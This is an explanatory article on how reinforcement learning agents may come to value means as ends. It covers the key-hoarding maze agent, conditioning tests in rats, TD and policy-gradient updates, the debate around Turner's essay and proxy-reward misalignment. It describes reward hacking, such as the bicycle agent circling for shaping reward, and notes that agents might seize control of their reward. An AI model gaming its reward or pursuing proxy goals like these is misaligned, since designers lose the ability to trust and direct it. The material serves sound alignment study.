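# How instrumental subgoals turn into terminal values under reinforcement learning

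## Means, ends and the tests that tell them apart

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from reward. The term covers both a branch of artificial intelligence, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can, and a family of theories about how animals and people learn. In all these cases, the agent soon comes to seek things that bring no reward themselves but lead to it. For example, a rat approaches the light that comes before food, and a person works for money. The agent usually stops seeking such a subgoal when it no longer leads to reward. Sometimes the agent keeps seeking it, which raises the question of whether the agent now wants for its own sake something it first wanted only as a means.

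*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes a case of this in a neural network trained to play a maze game with keys and chests. Only opening chests earned reward, and opening a chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth fetching. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent routinely gathered all the keys before it opened the remaining chests, although the surplus keys could open nothing and fetching them only delayed the reward.

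The researchers call this goal misgeneralization. The agent remains competent in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the one its designers rewarded. They consider gathering keys a plausible description of the agent's goal, but allow that another objective might also fit its behaviour. What would show that the agent values keys for their own sake?

### Reward, value and policy

In reinforcement learning, a reward is a number assigned to an outcome for its own sake, while a value is a forecast of the reward that will follow from a state or an action, usually with later rewards counting for less. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2025), a review of how people acquire their wants, uses the example of a fridge and a bar of chocolate. Someone assigns a reward of 0 to the fridge and 10 to the chocolate. The full set of such numbers, one for each outcome, is that person's reward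 function. The person also believes that opening the fridge leads to chocolate with probability 0.9, so opening it has a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9, even though the fridge's own reward is still 0. Rigoli calls an outcome an end if its reward is not zero, so an outcome with zero reward may be a means but is never an end.

An agent's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into what it does. In deep reinforcement learning, this rule is a neural network. When choosing an action, a model-based agent works out where each option would lead and how much it values the result. A model-free agent instead relies on habits or on cached values, which are estimates it stored earlier as it received rewards. According to Sharpe, Batchelor and Schoenbaum (2017) in *Preconditioned cues have no value*, a model-based agent infers a cue's value from the events that the cue leads to, whereas a cached value attaches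 directly to the cue. Caching saves computation but leads to errors when the world changes.

Food is a primary reward for a hungry rat because the rat wants it without having to learn to. For a program, the primary reward is the signal that the designer set. A conditioned reinforcer is a once neutral stimulus that strengthens behaviour because it was previously paired with primary reward. As Fernando, Murray and Milton (2013) note in *The amygdala*, the usual human example is money, which has no primary reinforcing value but still motivates people to save for a long time and learn new skills.

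An instrumental subgoal is something an agent seeks because it leads to something else the agent seeks. A terminal value is something an agent seeks for its own sake, whether or not it leads to anything else. Ethics makes a similar distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) explains intrinsic value as the value a thing has "in itself" or "for its own sake", and extrinsic value as all other value. But moral philosophers want to know what is good, while the question about the maze agent is only what it treats as good, so keys could be a terminal value for a program even if they benefit no one.

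A single choice rarely shows whether someone values a thing as a means or as an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a hypothetical AI assistant that watches a woman named Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. Alice may enjoy vegetables more, in which case eating them is an end in itself, or she may eat them for the sake of something else. The assistant observes the same choice in both cases, so if it has to build a proxy reward function, which stands in for what Alice really wants, it can easily record a means as an end.

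### Four reasons to go on collecting keys

The maze agent may still expect the keys to pay. In all its experience there was a chest for every key, so nothing has taught it that an eighth key is useless where there are four chests. On this account its wants are what they always were and its beliefs are out of date. (For a program, to expect something is just to compute or store a prediction.)

The agent may be acting from habit. Fernando and colleagues distinguish goal-directed action, which depends on the agent's representation of the outcome, from stimulus-response behaviour, which a cue triggers and which continues even when the outcome has lost its value. If its behaviour were of the second kind, the agent would move towards a key when it saw one, without evaluating keys or chests. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* describes a clear case in rats. They kept pressing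 a lever for food that the experimenters had paired with nausea, even though they visited the food tray less and so had evidently stopped wanting the food.

A stale cached value is different because the agent does evaluate the key, using a number it stored when keys led to chests. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* explains how such a number can persist after it stops being accurate. When an animal's bodily state changes, the value of the primary reward changes immediately, but the cached value of the cue stays the same until the animal next encounters that reward.

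Or the key may have become an acquired reward, a once neutral outcome that the reward function now assigns its own value. The key is a terminal value only in this case. The agent is not mistaken about what keys lead to, so better information about chests would not stop it from valuing keys.

More than one of these can be true of the same agent. Rigoli concludes from animal experiments that a cue one step removed from food works partly as a means to the food and partly as an end in itself.

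### Stopping the reward

The oldest test is extinction, in which the experimenter lets the cue or action occur repeatedly without reward and watches the learned response decline. All four explanations predict persistence in the early trials, since any agent needs some experience before it can learn that the rewards have stopped. Persistence is more informative after the agent has had ample opportunity to learn this, but most behaviour does not last that long. *Dopamine role in learning and action inference* replots an experiment in which animals pressed a lever until they had earned either 120 or 360 rewards. When pressing no longer produced rewards, both groups eventually pressed less.

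A decline is just as hard to interpret. Fernando and colleagues stress that during extinction the animal forms a new memory, tied to the place where the reward stopped, which inhibits the old memory without erasing it. A response that has vanished in one chamber can therefore return in another, and Rigoli infers that the cue may have kept its value throughout. Rigoli's review also reports that conditioned reinforcers gradually stop motivating choice, while Fernando and colleagues' review calls them strongly resistant to extinction. They can both be right if the decline is slow, but then no particular rate of decline distinguishes an end from a persistent means.

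### Spoiling the reward

Devaluation tests whether the agent is still working for the reward. The experimenter makes the food worthless to the animal, either by pairing it with a drug that causes nausea or by letting the animal eat its fill, and then gives the animal a chance to act. An animal that seeks the cue only because it expects food should lose interest in the cue from the start of the test.

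The experimenter has to withhold the food during the test, because otherwise the spoiled food punishes the action directly and even a habit will weaken. In the amphetamine study, devaluing the food did not reduce pressing in rats given no further drug treatment, but they cut back once the lever delivered the nauseating food again. The animal also has to know that the food has lost its worth. Rigoli describes a 1992 experiment by Balleine, who taught hungry rats to press a lever for food and then fed some of them until they were full. With the food withheld, the full rats pressed as often as the hungry ones. They had eaten that food only when hungry and had not discovered that it was worth little on a full stomach. When pressing produced food again, they stopped after a few trials. An observer who saw only the first part of the test could have concluded that the rats were pressing out of habit,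 or even that they valued pressing for its own sake.

If the animal persists after a devaluation that meets both conditions, it is not acting for the sake of the food. Habit, stale value and acquired reward could each still explain the behavior, because none of them depends on the food's current value.

### Making the subgoal useless

The maze experiment keeps the reward's value the same but changes the setting so that the subgoal no longer helps. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares two reward functions for a game of this kind, one that rewards only opening chests and one that also rewards collecting keys. In most mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests, the best behaviour is nearly the same under both, since an agent needs keys to open chests. With 10 keys and 3 chests, an agent that cares only about chests should open the three as fast as it can, while an agent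 that also cares about keys will usually do best to make long detours for every key within reach. In mazes with few keys, an observer can hardly tell the two agents apart, and the training process has almost no occasion to reward one more than the other.

An agent that hoards keys in a key-rich maze is not choosing its actions by accurately predicting the reward from chests. It is hard to conclude more than that, because the agent could have carried a mistaken expectation, a habit or a stale value into the new maze as easily as a terminal value. It cannot be replaying a memorised sequence of moves, since it finds its way to keys through mazes it has never seen. But it could do this by following a rule such as "go to the nearest key", which can be a habit.

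### Learning a new action

In all three tests the agent repeats something it already does, which makes habit hard to exclude. In the new-response test, it has to learn a new action. In the version that Fernando and colleagues define, the experimenter first pairs a cue, such as a tone, with food, then gives the rat two levers. One lever produces the tone, the other produces nothing, and neither produces food. A habit is a link between a situation and a response that past reward has strengthened, so the rat can't already have one for a lever it has never pressed. The second lever shows how much the rat would press out of restlessness. If the rat comes to press the tone lever more, the tone must have strengthened the pressing.

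Rigoli points out that the rat might still be pressing in the hope of food. Sharpe and colleagues found that expecting food is not always enough to make a rat press. They played rats two sounds, A and then B, without food, and later followed B with sucrose pellets. The rats came to visit the food port when they heard A, so they had connected it with food. Yet they pressed a lever that produced A no more than one that produced a control sound, although they did work for B. Other rats learned that B predicted food before they first heard A followed by B, and these rats did press for A. Sharpe and colleagues also cite experiments in which inferred value did support new responses, so the hope of food could still explain the pressing unless the experimenter also spoils the food.

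The table sets out what each explanation predicts.

| Why the agent seeks the subgoal | Reward stopped | Reward spoiled | Subgoal made useless | New action that yields only the subgoal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It expects the subgoal to pay | Persists until it learns otherwise | Stops at once, if it knows the reward is spoiled | Stops, if it can tell the subgoal is useless | May learn it |
| Habit | Persists, then fades | Persists | Persists when the usual cue appears | Does not learn it |
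| Stale cached value | Persists until experience corrects the estimate | Persists until it meets the spoiled reward | Persists until experience corrects the estimate | Learns it, at least for a while |
| Acquired reward | Persists, though the reward may wear off | Persists | Persists | Learns it |

Combining devaluation with the new-response test rules out both expectation and habit as explanations. Parkinson and colleagues did this in 2005, and their rats still worked for the cue. Rigoli takes the result as proof that the cue had become valuable in itself, while Sharpe and colleagues take it to show that value cached in the cue is enough to support the behaviour. Rigoli anticipates the objection that a cached value is by definition not part of a reward function. Rigoli replies that this is too strict, because anyone who thinks a reward function can be learned must be open to stored values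 entering it. This reply establishes that a cached value could become part of the reward function, but it is less certain that this happened in those rats, since an outdated estimate of the cue's value would also have kept them pressing.

An instrumental value is a forecast of reward, so an agent that is still learning should revise it when the cue repeatedly appears and no reward follows. A terminal value predicts nothing, so the same experience gives the agent no error to correct, although an acquired terminal value might fade for other reasons. This test only works while the agent is learning. Langosco and colleagues did not train their maze agent in the key-rich mazes where they tested it, and a network that has stopped changing keeps an outdated forecast indefinitely. Until such an agent is allowed to learn again, we cannot tell whether it keeps collecting keys because of an outdated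 forecast or a terminal value.

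## How reinforcement learning gives value to a subgoal and takes it away

Whether an agent keeps seeking a useless key depends partly on how it learned to seek keys. Some agents store a forecast of the reward that each thing leads to, while others store only a tendency to act in certain ways. The standard method for learning forecasts is temporal-difference learning, in which the agent uses each new forecast to correct the one it made a moment earlier. Computer scientists use this method to train programs, and psychologists and neuroscientists use it to model how animals learn from cues.

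### Correcting one forecast with the next

A driver who expects to be home in half an hour and then meets a traffic jam can revise the estimate on the spot, without waiting for the journey to end. A temporal-difference learner does the same with forecasts of reward. It stores a value V(s) for each situation, or state, s. When it moves from s to the next state s′ and receives a reward r on the way, it makes this update:

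V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The V(s) on the right is the old forecast. After the move the agent has a better one, r + γV(s′), which adds the reward it has just received to its forecast from the new state. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The difference in the square brackets is the temporal-difference error. It is positive when things have gone better than the agent forecast and negative when worse. The learning rate α is the fraction of the error that the agent corrects each time.

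Suppose that food worth 1 always follows a light, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. The light's value starts at 0. No reward follows the food, so V(s′) is 0 and the better forecast is 1. On the first pairing, the error is 1 and the light's value rises to 0.1. On the second, the error is 0.9 and the value rises to 0.19. Each pairing removes a tenth of the remaining error, so after n pairings the value is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 0.65 after 10 pairings and 0.99 after 44.

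The discount factor affects the value of a tone that comes one step before the light. It didn't affect the light's value, because the food comes immediately after the light. No food arrives on the step from tone to light, so r is 0 and the tone's value climbs towards 0.9 times the value of the light. The value of a cue one step before the tone would climb towards 0.81 times the value of the light. Value therefore spreads backwards from the food to cues that food has never directly followed.

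The same update also takes the value away. If the food stops after the light has reached its full value of 1, the better forecast becomes 0. Each time the light then appears without food, the update removes a tenth of the remaining value. After n such trials the value is 0.9ⁿ, which is about 0.35 after 10 trials and 0.10 after 22.

### Why a stored value works like a reward

The update adds r and γV(s′), so a move into a state with a high value produces a positive error even if it brings no reward. In one common design, the actor–critic, this error also trains the agent's behaviour. The critic learns values, and the actor chooses actions. A positive error makes the actor more likely to repeat the action it just took, and a negative error makes it less likely. If an action turns on the light, the light's value strengthens that action much as food would. This is why researchers identify conditioned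 reinforcement with the learned value function.

*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, says that the value function corresponds to secondary, or conditioned, reward, in which "learned predictions of reward act as reward themselves". The paper traces the idea of secondary reward to the psychologist Clark Hull, who held that all motivation comes either from bodily needs or from stimuli that have been present when those needs were met.

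Most psychologists came to reject Hull's account of curiosity, for reasons that bear on how to recognise a terminal value. Singh and colleagues report that children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned that exploring leads to food or comfort. The chance to explore also keeps motivating animals without further pairing with a primary reward, whereas a conditioned reinforcer loses its power unless the pairing is often renewed. Singh and colleagues conclude that evolution built curiosity in as a primary reward. An acquired terminal value has to be learned, so it could not appear before learning, but it could last without renewed pairings.

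A lasting value of this kind would have to be part of r in the update. The agent revises V whenever there is an error, but nothing in the equation changes r, so temporal-difference learning by itself never turns a means into an end. For the light to become a terminal value, another process has to add it to the reward function. Rigoli believes that conditioned reinforcement does this in animals and people, and a programmer can do it by including means in the reward function.

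### A lever that produces only the light

The new-response test shows the difference between a forecast and an acquired reward. The light starts at its full value of 1, and the agent finds a lever that turns on the light but never produces food. We can treat pressing the lever as a state that leads to the light, with a starting value of 0. The first press raises the lever's value by 0.1 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.09. But because the light appeared without food, its own value falls to 0.9, so it has slightly less value to pass back to the lever on the second press.

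After n presses, the lever's value is 0.09 × n × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹. It rises as long as it is below 0.9 times the light's current value. The two are equal after the ninth press, when both are about 0.35, so the tenth press leaves the lever's value unchanged. Each later press lowers it.

Now suppose the light is also an acquired reward, so its appearance counts as a reward of 0.3 in addition to its value as a sign of food. The table compares the two cases.

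| Presses | Value of the light as a sign of food | Value of the lever if the light is only a sign of food | Value of the lever if the light also counts as a reward of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| 30 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.41 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.32 |

In both cases, the agent learns to value the lever during the first ten presses. An experimenter who did not know the learning rate could not tell from such a short test whether the light was a terminal value. The lever's value then declines in both cases, but it ends up at 0 if the light is only a sign of food and at 0.3 if the light is also a reward.

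An experimenter could also miss a real terminal value. Suppose each press takes effort that subtracts 0.2 from the agent's reward. The agent that treats the light as a reward will keep pressing, because in the long run the lever is worth 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 to it. But if the light's acquired reward were only 0.1, the lever would end up at −0.1 and the agent would stop, although it still wanted the light for its own sake. Giving up on a subgoal is therefore evidence that the agent doesn't value it enough to make the effort, but the agent may still value it to some degree.

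### Stopping the food, spoiling it and switching off learning

The agent in the example is model-free. A model-based agent would store its reward function separately from its beliefs about what leads to what, which Rigoli calls the transition function. In the example, its transition function would give the probability that food follows the light, which is 1 after long training, and its reward function would give food a reward of 1. It would multiply the two each time it needed the light's value.

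When the food stops, the model-free agent's value for the light falls as 0.9ⁿ. The model-based agent still values food as much as before, but it has to learn that the light no longer leads to food. If it corrects a tenth of the error in its probability estimate on each trial, the estimate also falls as 0.9ⁿ, and so does the value it computes for the light. That value can fall much faster if the agent has another way to detect the change, such as seeing that the food dispenser is empty. The speed of extinction is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent is model-free or model-based.

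A model-based agent that notices on its first press that the lever turns on the light can immediately work out the lever's value. By then it puts the probability of food after the light at 0.9, so the lever is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and that value can only fall afterward. By contrast, the model-free agent's value for the lever starts near zero and takes nine presses to peak. The difference would be less clear if the model-based agent also needed many presses to learn what the lever does.

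Now suppose the experimenter spoils the food, so that it is worth 0 to the agent, and the agent has not encountered the light since. The model-based agent multiplies a probability of 1 by a reward of 0, so it immediately values the light at 0 and has no reason to press a lever for it. The model-free agent still stores a value of 1 for the light, because the update changes a state's value only when the agent passes through that state.

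If this agent now gets the lever, it will learn to press it, and its values will exactly match those in the table's third column, because the calculation doesn't depend on what the food is currently worth. A stale value could have kept the rats in Parkinson and colleagues' experiment pressing in the same way. To learn that the light has become worthless, the model-free agent has to see it followed by spoiled food or by nothing, and even then it corrects the stored value by only a tenth at a time.

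If learning is switched off by setting α to 0, the model-free agent's value for the light stays at 1 however often the light appears without food. If the model-based agent's knowledge is also fixed, it keeps predicting food with probability 1 and also keeps seeking the light. Spoiling the food affects this agent only if it observes the food's current worth, for example by sensing whether it is hungry, and not if "food is worth 1" is part of its fixed knowledge. Neither agent can learn what a new lever is worth, so the new-response test can't be used.

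A deep reinforcement learning agent uses a neural network, and everything the network has learned is in its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Training adjusts the weights, and researchers normally freeze them before testing the agent. However many useless keys the agent then collects, its weights stay the same, so extinction in the usual sense cannot occur.

A frozen network can still respond to what happens within an episode (one run of the task from start to finish). Some networks have a memory that carries information from step to step. A language model takes the whole text so far as its input. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (Asadulaev, Ognev et al., 2026) therefore defines the model's state as the prompt plus all the tokens (words or pieces of words) produced so far. If some training mazes had contained chests that would not open, training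 could have produced a network that tries a few keys and then gives up. Its weights would not need to change during the episode, because its input would include the earlier failures.

Giving up in this way looks like extinction, but it lasts only until the episode ends. The next episode starts with an empty memory and the same weights as before, so the agent tries the keys again. A researcher can distinguish this giving up from ordinary learning by running several episodes in a row. If no training maze had contained a useless key, training would not have specifically rewarded the network for reacting to failure, although a language model might do so anyway because of what it learned from text.

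### Training a policy without storing values

Many programs learn their behaviour without using a table of values or a critic. In policy-gradient training, the agent plays through an episode, and the training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the actions in that episode more likely if they earned a lot of reward. In the simplest version, called REINFORCE, the update after each action is

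θ ← θ + αG∇ln π(a|s)

Here θ stands for the weights, π(a|s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s, and G is the total reward from that point to the end of the episode. ∇ln π(a|s) is the direction of weight change that most quickly raises the probability of action a. The update does not contain V, so if the agent picks up a key and later opens a chest, the update makes picking up the key more likely without recording how much the key is worth.

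Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) applies the idea to language models. It is a variant of PPO, an older method that uses a separate critic. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO changes only one part of PPO, replacing the critic's estimates with a comparison among several attempts at the same task. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If four attempts earn 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the successful attempts score +1 and the others −1. When only the final result earns reward, every token in an attempt receives the same score. In a task with keys and chests, fetching the key would get as much credit as opening the chest.

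Suppose chests stop giving reward but the agent continues to learn. In REINFORCE, the return G is 0 after every action, so every update is 0 and the policy doesn't change. In GRPO, all the attempts in a group earn the same reward, so every score is 0. *A First-Principles Derivation* describes such groups as leaving the gradient empty. The agent keeps fetching keys because no other action earns more reward.

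Some versions of REINFORCE subtract a baseline, an estimate of the reward the agent usually gets from that state. When the chests stop giving reward, fetching the key and leaving it both fall short of an outdated baseline by the same amount, and the effects on the policy cancel out on average. GRPO's objective usually also includes a term that penalises the policy for moving away from an earlier reference policy. If the reference policy did not tend to fetch keys, this term could gradually undo that tendency, whether or not keys were useful.

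An agent that chooses by values stored through temporal-difference learning becomes indifferent to the key as the key's value falls to 0. An agent trained by policy gradients can keep a strong preference for the key even when it no longer leads to reward. It abandons the key reliably only if some alternative earns more, such as when fetching useless keys delays a reward that is still available. So we can expect agents that learn to forecast reward to give up a useless means eventually, but we can't expect this of every agent that learns from reward.

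Recent work on language models casts doubt on the idea that an agent trained without a critic can have habits but no cached values. Asadulaev and colleagues argue that training without a critic still provides information about value. They show that, under certain simplifying assumptions, the signal that passes backwards through the network during training is on average the value gradient, the rate at which expected future reward changes as the state changes. For real language models, which pick one discrete token at a time, they derive a bound on how far the signal can depart from the value gradient. However, their result concerns the signal that adjusts the weights, and a network could receive that signal without learning to store any forecast of reward.

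Other researchers have looked for forecasts inside the network. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) uses a probe, a small separate model that reads a network's internal activity, to estimate how much reward the language model being trained can expect on a given prompt. The researchers tried this with four language models, the largest of which was GPT-OSS-120B. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a small subset of neurons encodes the expected value of the model's current state. The researchers trained their probe to minimise the temporal-difference error from step to step, because a probe that learns only to predict the final reward can succeed by picking up fixed features of the question, such as how hard it is.

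Both findings suggest that a language model can contain something like a value function that nobody set out to build. But a probe can find information that the network doesn't use to choose its actions. To show that the network uses its internal value estimate, researchers would have to change the estimate and see whether the choices change too. Until then, if an agent trained without a critic keeps pursuing a useless subgoal, the cause could be either a habit or an outdated value estimate.

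### Why training does not settle what the agent is after

Suppose that in every rewarded episode the agent took a key and then used it to open a chest. It might be following two separate rules, "take keys" and "open chests when you have a key". Or it might be following one rule, "take keys in order to open chests", which would make it leave a key alone when there was no chest to open. Both possibilities lead to the same moves in the training mazes.

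When two rules produce the same actions in training, neither an observer nor the training process can distinguish them, as with the two reward functions for the maze game. The updates depend on the agent's actions and the reward that follows, which are the same under either rule. Reward strengthens whichever rule the agent is using. More episodes of the same kind strengthen it further but don't make it more likely to be the rule the designers intended.

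Something other than the reward must therefore determine which rule the agent learns. It may be the structure of the network, its initial weights, the order in which it learned things, or a tendency of training to find simpler rules first. "Take keys" is the simpler rule, and an agent could learn it before learning what chests require.

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) uses this kind of reasoning to make a general argument about agents trained by policy gradients. Turner claims that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and opposes the common assumption that a capable agent trained by reward will come to want reward. He suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", since "reward" sounds like something the agent must enjoy or desire.

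In Turner's example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is processing rubbish and bins at the time, so each press strengthens computations such as one that makes the robot grasp when rubbish is in the middle of its view. If the robot later discovers that the button updates its network, Turner sees no reason why it should then want to press it. Thoughts about the button played no part in its past successes, so the reward has not strengthened them.

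Turner argues that selecting agents that get a lot of reward need not produce agents that pursue reward, because training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training that selects for getting reward also selects for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. Turner adds that evolution selected organisms for passing on their genes, yet did not produce organisms whose overriding aim is to do so.

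Theorems guarantee that some reinforcement learning algorithms will find the policy that earns the most reward, but only under certain conditions. Turner points out that real-world agents don't meet these conditions, because no sensible agent tries every possible action. A person can avoid becoming addicted to a drug by never taking it, however rewarding it would have been. Similarly, an agent that already cares about clearing away rubbish might avoid pressing the button because it foresees that doing so would change what it cares about.

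The argument explains how the agent in the maze could keep taking keys after they stop being useful. Taking keys contributed to every success, so reward strengthened whatever computation made the agent take them, and that computation need not have referred to chests. But the argument does not show that the agent values keys. Many of the computations Turner describes are rules that link a sight to a movement, and an agent that runs on such rules has habits rather than values. For keys to be a terminal value, the agent would have to evaluate outcomes and count having keys as good. Reward could strengthen that kind of computation too, if the network had already begun to form it.

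Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI systems from human feedback, raised the main objection in the discussion under the essay. He agrees that trained policies probably don't purely optimise anything. But he argues that if a system understands the world well, a policy of choosing whatever it expects to bring reward will tend to get more reward than a policy of trying to complete the task. Training favours policies that get more reward, so he expects it to find reward-seeking ones over time. An agent would pursue the task instead only if reward matched task completion perfectly in practice, which he calls an extremely strong condition.

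Steve Byrnes replied that the match between reward and task might only need to be good at the beginning. From its first few successes, an agent might come to want to complete the task, to get reward, or both, and what it wants by then affects what it does and learns later. Lukas Finnveden thought this plausible if reward and task differed only in rare and extreme cases, such as the agent seizing control of the reward, but less plausible if there were always small differences. When people rate a system's answers, for example, the system may nearly always do slightly better by working out what the raters will like. Byrnes answered that a slight advantage in reward may not be decisive, since other features of training, such as methods that favour simpler networks, can counteract it.

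The participants disagree less about whether training can produce an agent with a goal other than reward than about how often it will. Chris van Merwijk, who co-wrote the earlier paper *Risks from Learned Optimization*, even objected that it already contained the essay's central idea. Turner acknowledged that the essay did not analyse agents that begin as language models. Such a model has been trained on text about reward before its reinforcement learning starts, so it could already have thoughts about reward for that learning to strengthen. Turner accepted in 2025 that this might well happen.

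The objection also applies to subgoals, and its strength depends on what the agent encountered in training. Suppose that one maze in a hundred has surplus keys, and that an agent that hoards them earns a fifth less reward in that maze. Hoarding then reduces the average reward across all the mazes by 0.2 per cent. Christiano's reasoning implies that enough training should eventually remove the hoarding, while Byrnes's reply implies that such a small difference might never overcome a bias toward the simpler rule. If no training maze has surplus keys, hoarding doesn't reduce reward at all, and even Christiano's argument gives no reason to expect training to produce an agent that takes keys only to open chests.

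## What happens when a means is rewarded as an end

In the maze game, the agent learned to chase keys even though only chests earned reward. A designer can produce the same behaviour directly by rewarding keys. A designer might do this because an agent rewarded only at a distant goal may wander for a long time before it has any success to learn from. Small rewards for progress, which researchers call reward shaping, give it guidance sooner.

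In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded an agent for driving a bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point (quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*). It earned reward on the part of each circle that took it towards the goal and received no penalty on the rest.

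### A bonus that cancels

Klassen reduces the problem to a row of positions that leads to a goal. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and the designer adds 3 for every step toward the goal. A step forward therefore gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so the agent gains 1 each time it goes forward and back. If it repeats this forever, it collects more than the 100 it would get for reaching the goal.

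Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a kind of bonus without this flaw in 1999. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for states that seem closer to success. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the usual reward plus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. In Klassen's example γ is 1 and the potentials along the row are 0, 3, 6 and 9. A step forward still earns an extra 3, but a step back now costs an extra 3. Going forward and back therefore earns 2 − 4 = −2, which is exactly what it cost before the designer added anything.

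The same cancellation happens on any path. If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T, its total discounted bonus is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials between the first and the last cancel. If γ is below 1 and the agent continues indefinitely, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) approaches 0, and the total is −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does. Because this total is the same for every policy, it can't change which policy is best. In a task that ends, the result still holds if the final state has a potential of 0.

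A plain bonus for a subgoal does not cancel out, so an agent that receives 3 every time it reaches a certain place earns 30 from ten visits. Such a bonus may do no harm in some environments, such as one where the agent can reach the place only once. But *Reward Shaping*, an online chapter, notes that Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse: under an assumption about the environment's possible transitions, no added bonus except the kind that cancels is sure to preserve the best policies.

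Cached values behave like potentials. In temporal-difference learning, the error on a step that brings no reward is γV(s′) − V(s), which is the shaping bonus with V in place of Φ. If the agent keeps circling back to a light that precedes food, the negative error each time it leaves without food cancels the positive error from arriving. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that the connection is exact for a common family of learning methods. Given the same experiences, a learner that receives the shaping bonus makes the same updates as one that receives no bonus but starts with Φ(s) added to its stored values. Under almost all the usual rules for choosing actions, the two are also equally likely to take any given action.

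A designer who wants an agent to fetch keys could give it a high initial estimate of the value of having a key, rather than a reward for having one. The agent would try keys sooner, and experience would correct the estimate if keys turned out to be useless, which it could not do for a reward.

### A small error in a three-state world

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, which Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy published at the AAAI conference in 2026, examines how much harm a reward for a means can do in a world with three states. In the common state, the agent earns 0. On each step that it tries to leave, it has only a small probability ε of reaching the instrumental state, where it earns −1 per step. From there it can stay or move on to the terminal state, where it earns a large reward M and then goes straight back to the common state. The designer wants the highest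 possible average reward per step.

Let M be 20 and ε be 1/100. An agent that always moves on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one step in each of the other two. It earns 20 − 1 = 19 every 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step, which is the highest average any policy can achieve. An agent that settles in the instrumental state averages −1 per step, the lowest possible.

Now suppose the agent learns from a proxy reward function that is correct except at the instrumental state, where it gives 1 instead of −1. Under the proxy, moving on earns 21 every 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step, while staying earns 1 per step. An agent that maximises the proxy will therefore stay, and its true average reward will be −1 per step. It stays even though the proxy gives twenty times as much for the terminal state, because it can collect the smaller reward on every step and the larger one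 only about once in a hundred steps.

The damage depends on the environment as well as the error. If the proxy reward at the instrumental state is p, staying earns p per step and moving on earns an average of (20 + p)/102 per step, so staying is better once p exceeds 20/101, or about 0.2. If ε is 1/15 instead, a round trip takes only 17 steps on average, and staying is better only if p exceeds 20/16 = 1.25, so the proxy reward of 1 that ruined the first agent would do no harm.

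| Chance of leaving the common state on each step (ε) | Average steps per round trip | True average reward for moving on | Proxy reward above which the agent stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 4 | 4.75 | 6.67 |
| 1/15 | 17 | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| 1/100 | 102 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 1/1000 | 1,002 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The change in behaviour is also abrupt. With ε at 1/15, an agent follows the best policy if the proxy reward is 1.24 and the worst if it is 1.26. A designer who increased the error slightly with each test would see no warning before the agent stopped reaching the terminal state.

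### Mixing reward with value

In this example, the instrumental state has a low reward but a high value, because the terminal state comes next. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* measures a state's value by how much more reward the agent will earn, starting there and following the best policy, than it would at the long-run average rate. With M = 20, ε = 1/100 and the common state's value set to 0, the instrumental state has a value of about 18.6 and the terminal state about 19.8. These values are almost equal, although the states' rewards are −1 and 20.

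A proxy reward function r̂ conflates reward and value if it is a mixture of the true reward r and the optimal value V*:

c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)r + βV*

Here β (0 < β ≤ 1) is the degree of conflation. The constants c > 0 and k are included because multiplying all rewards by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, doesn't change which policy is best. A mixture with β = 0.1 gives the three states rewards of 0, 0.96 and 19.98, almost exactly the proxy that trapped the agent.

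Less conflation would have been enough, since with these values of M and ε the agent stays in the instrumental state once β exceeds about 0.06. With ε at 1/15, the threshold is about 0.13. As ε shrinks towards 0, the threshold approaches 1/M. A larger terminal reward therefore makes the agent more sensitive to conflation, because it also raises the value of the state before it. The paper's Theorem 1 generalises this by showing that for any minimum degree of conflation, however small, there are values of M large enough and ε small enough that every policy that maximises the proxy earns a true average of −1.

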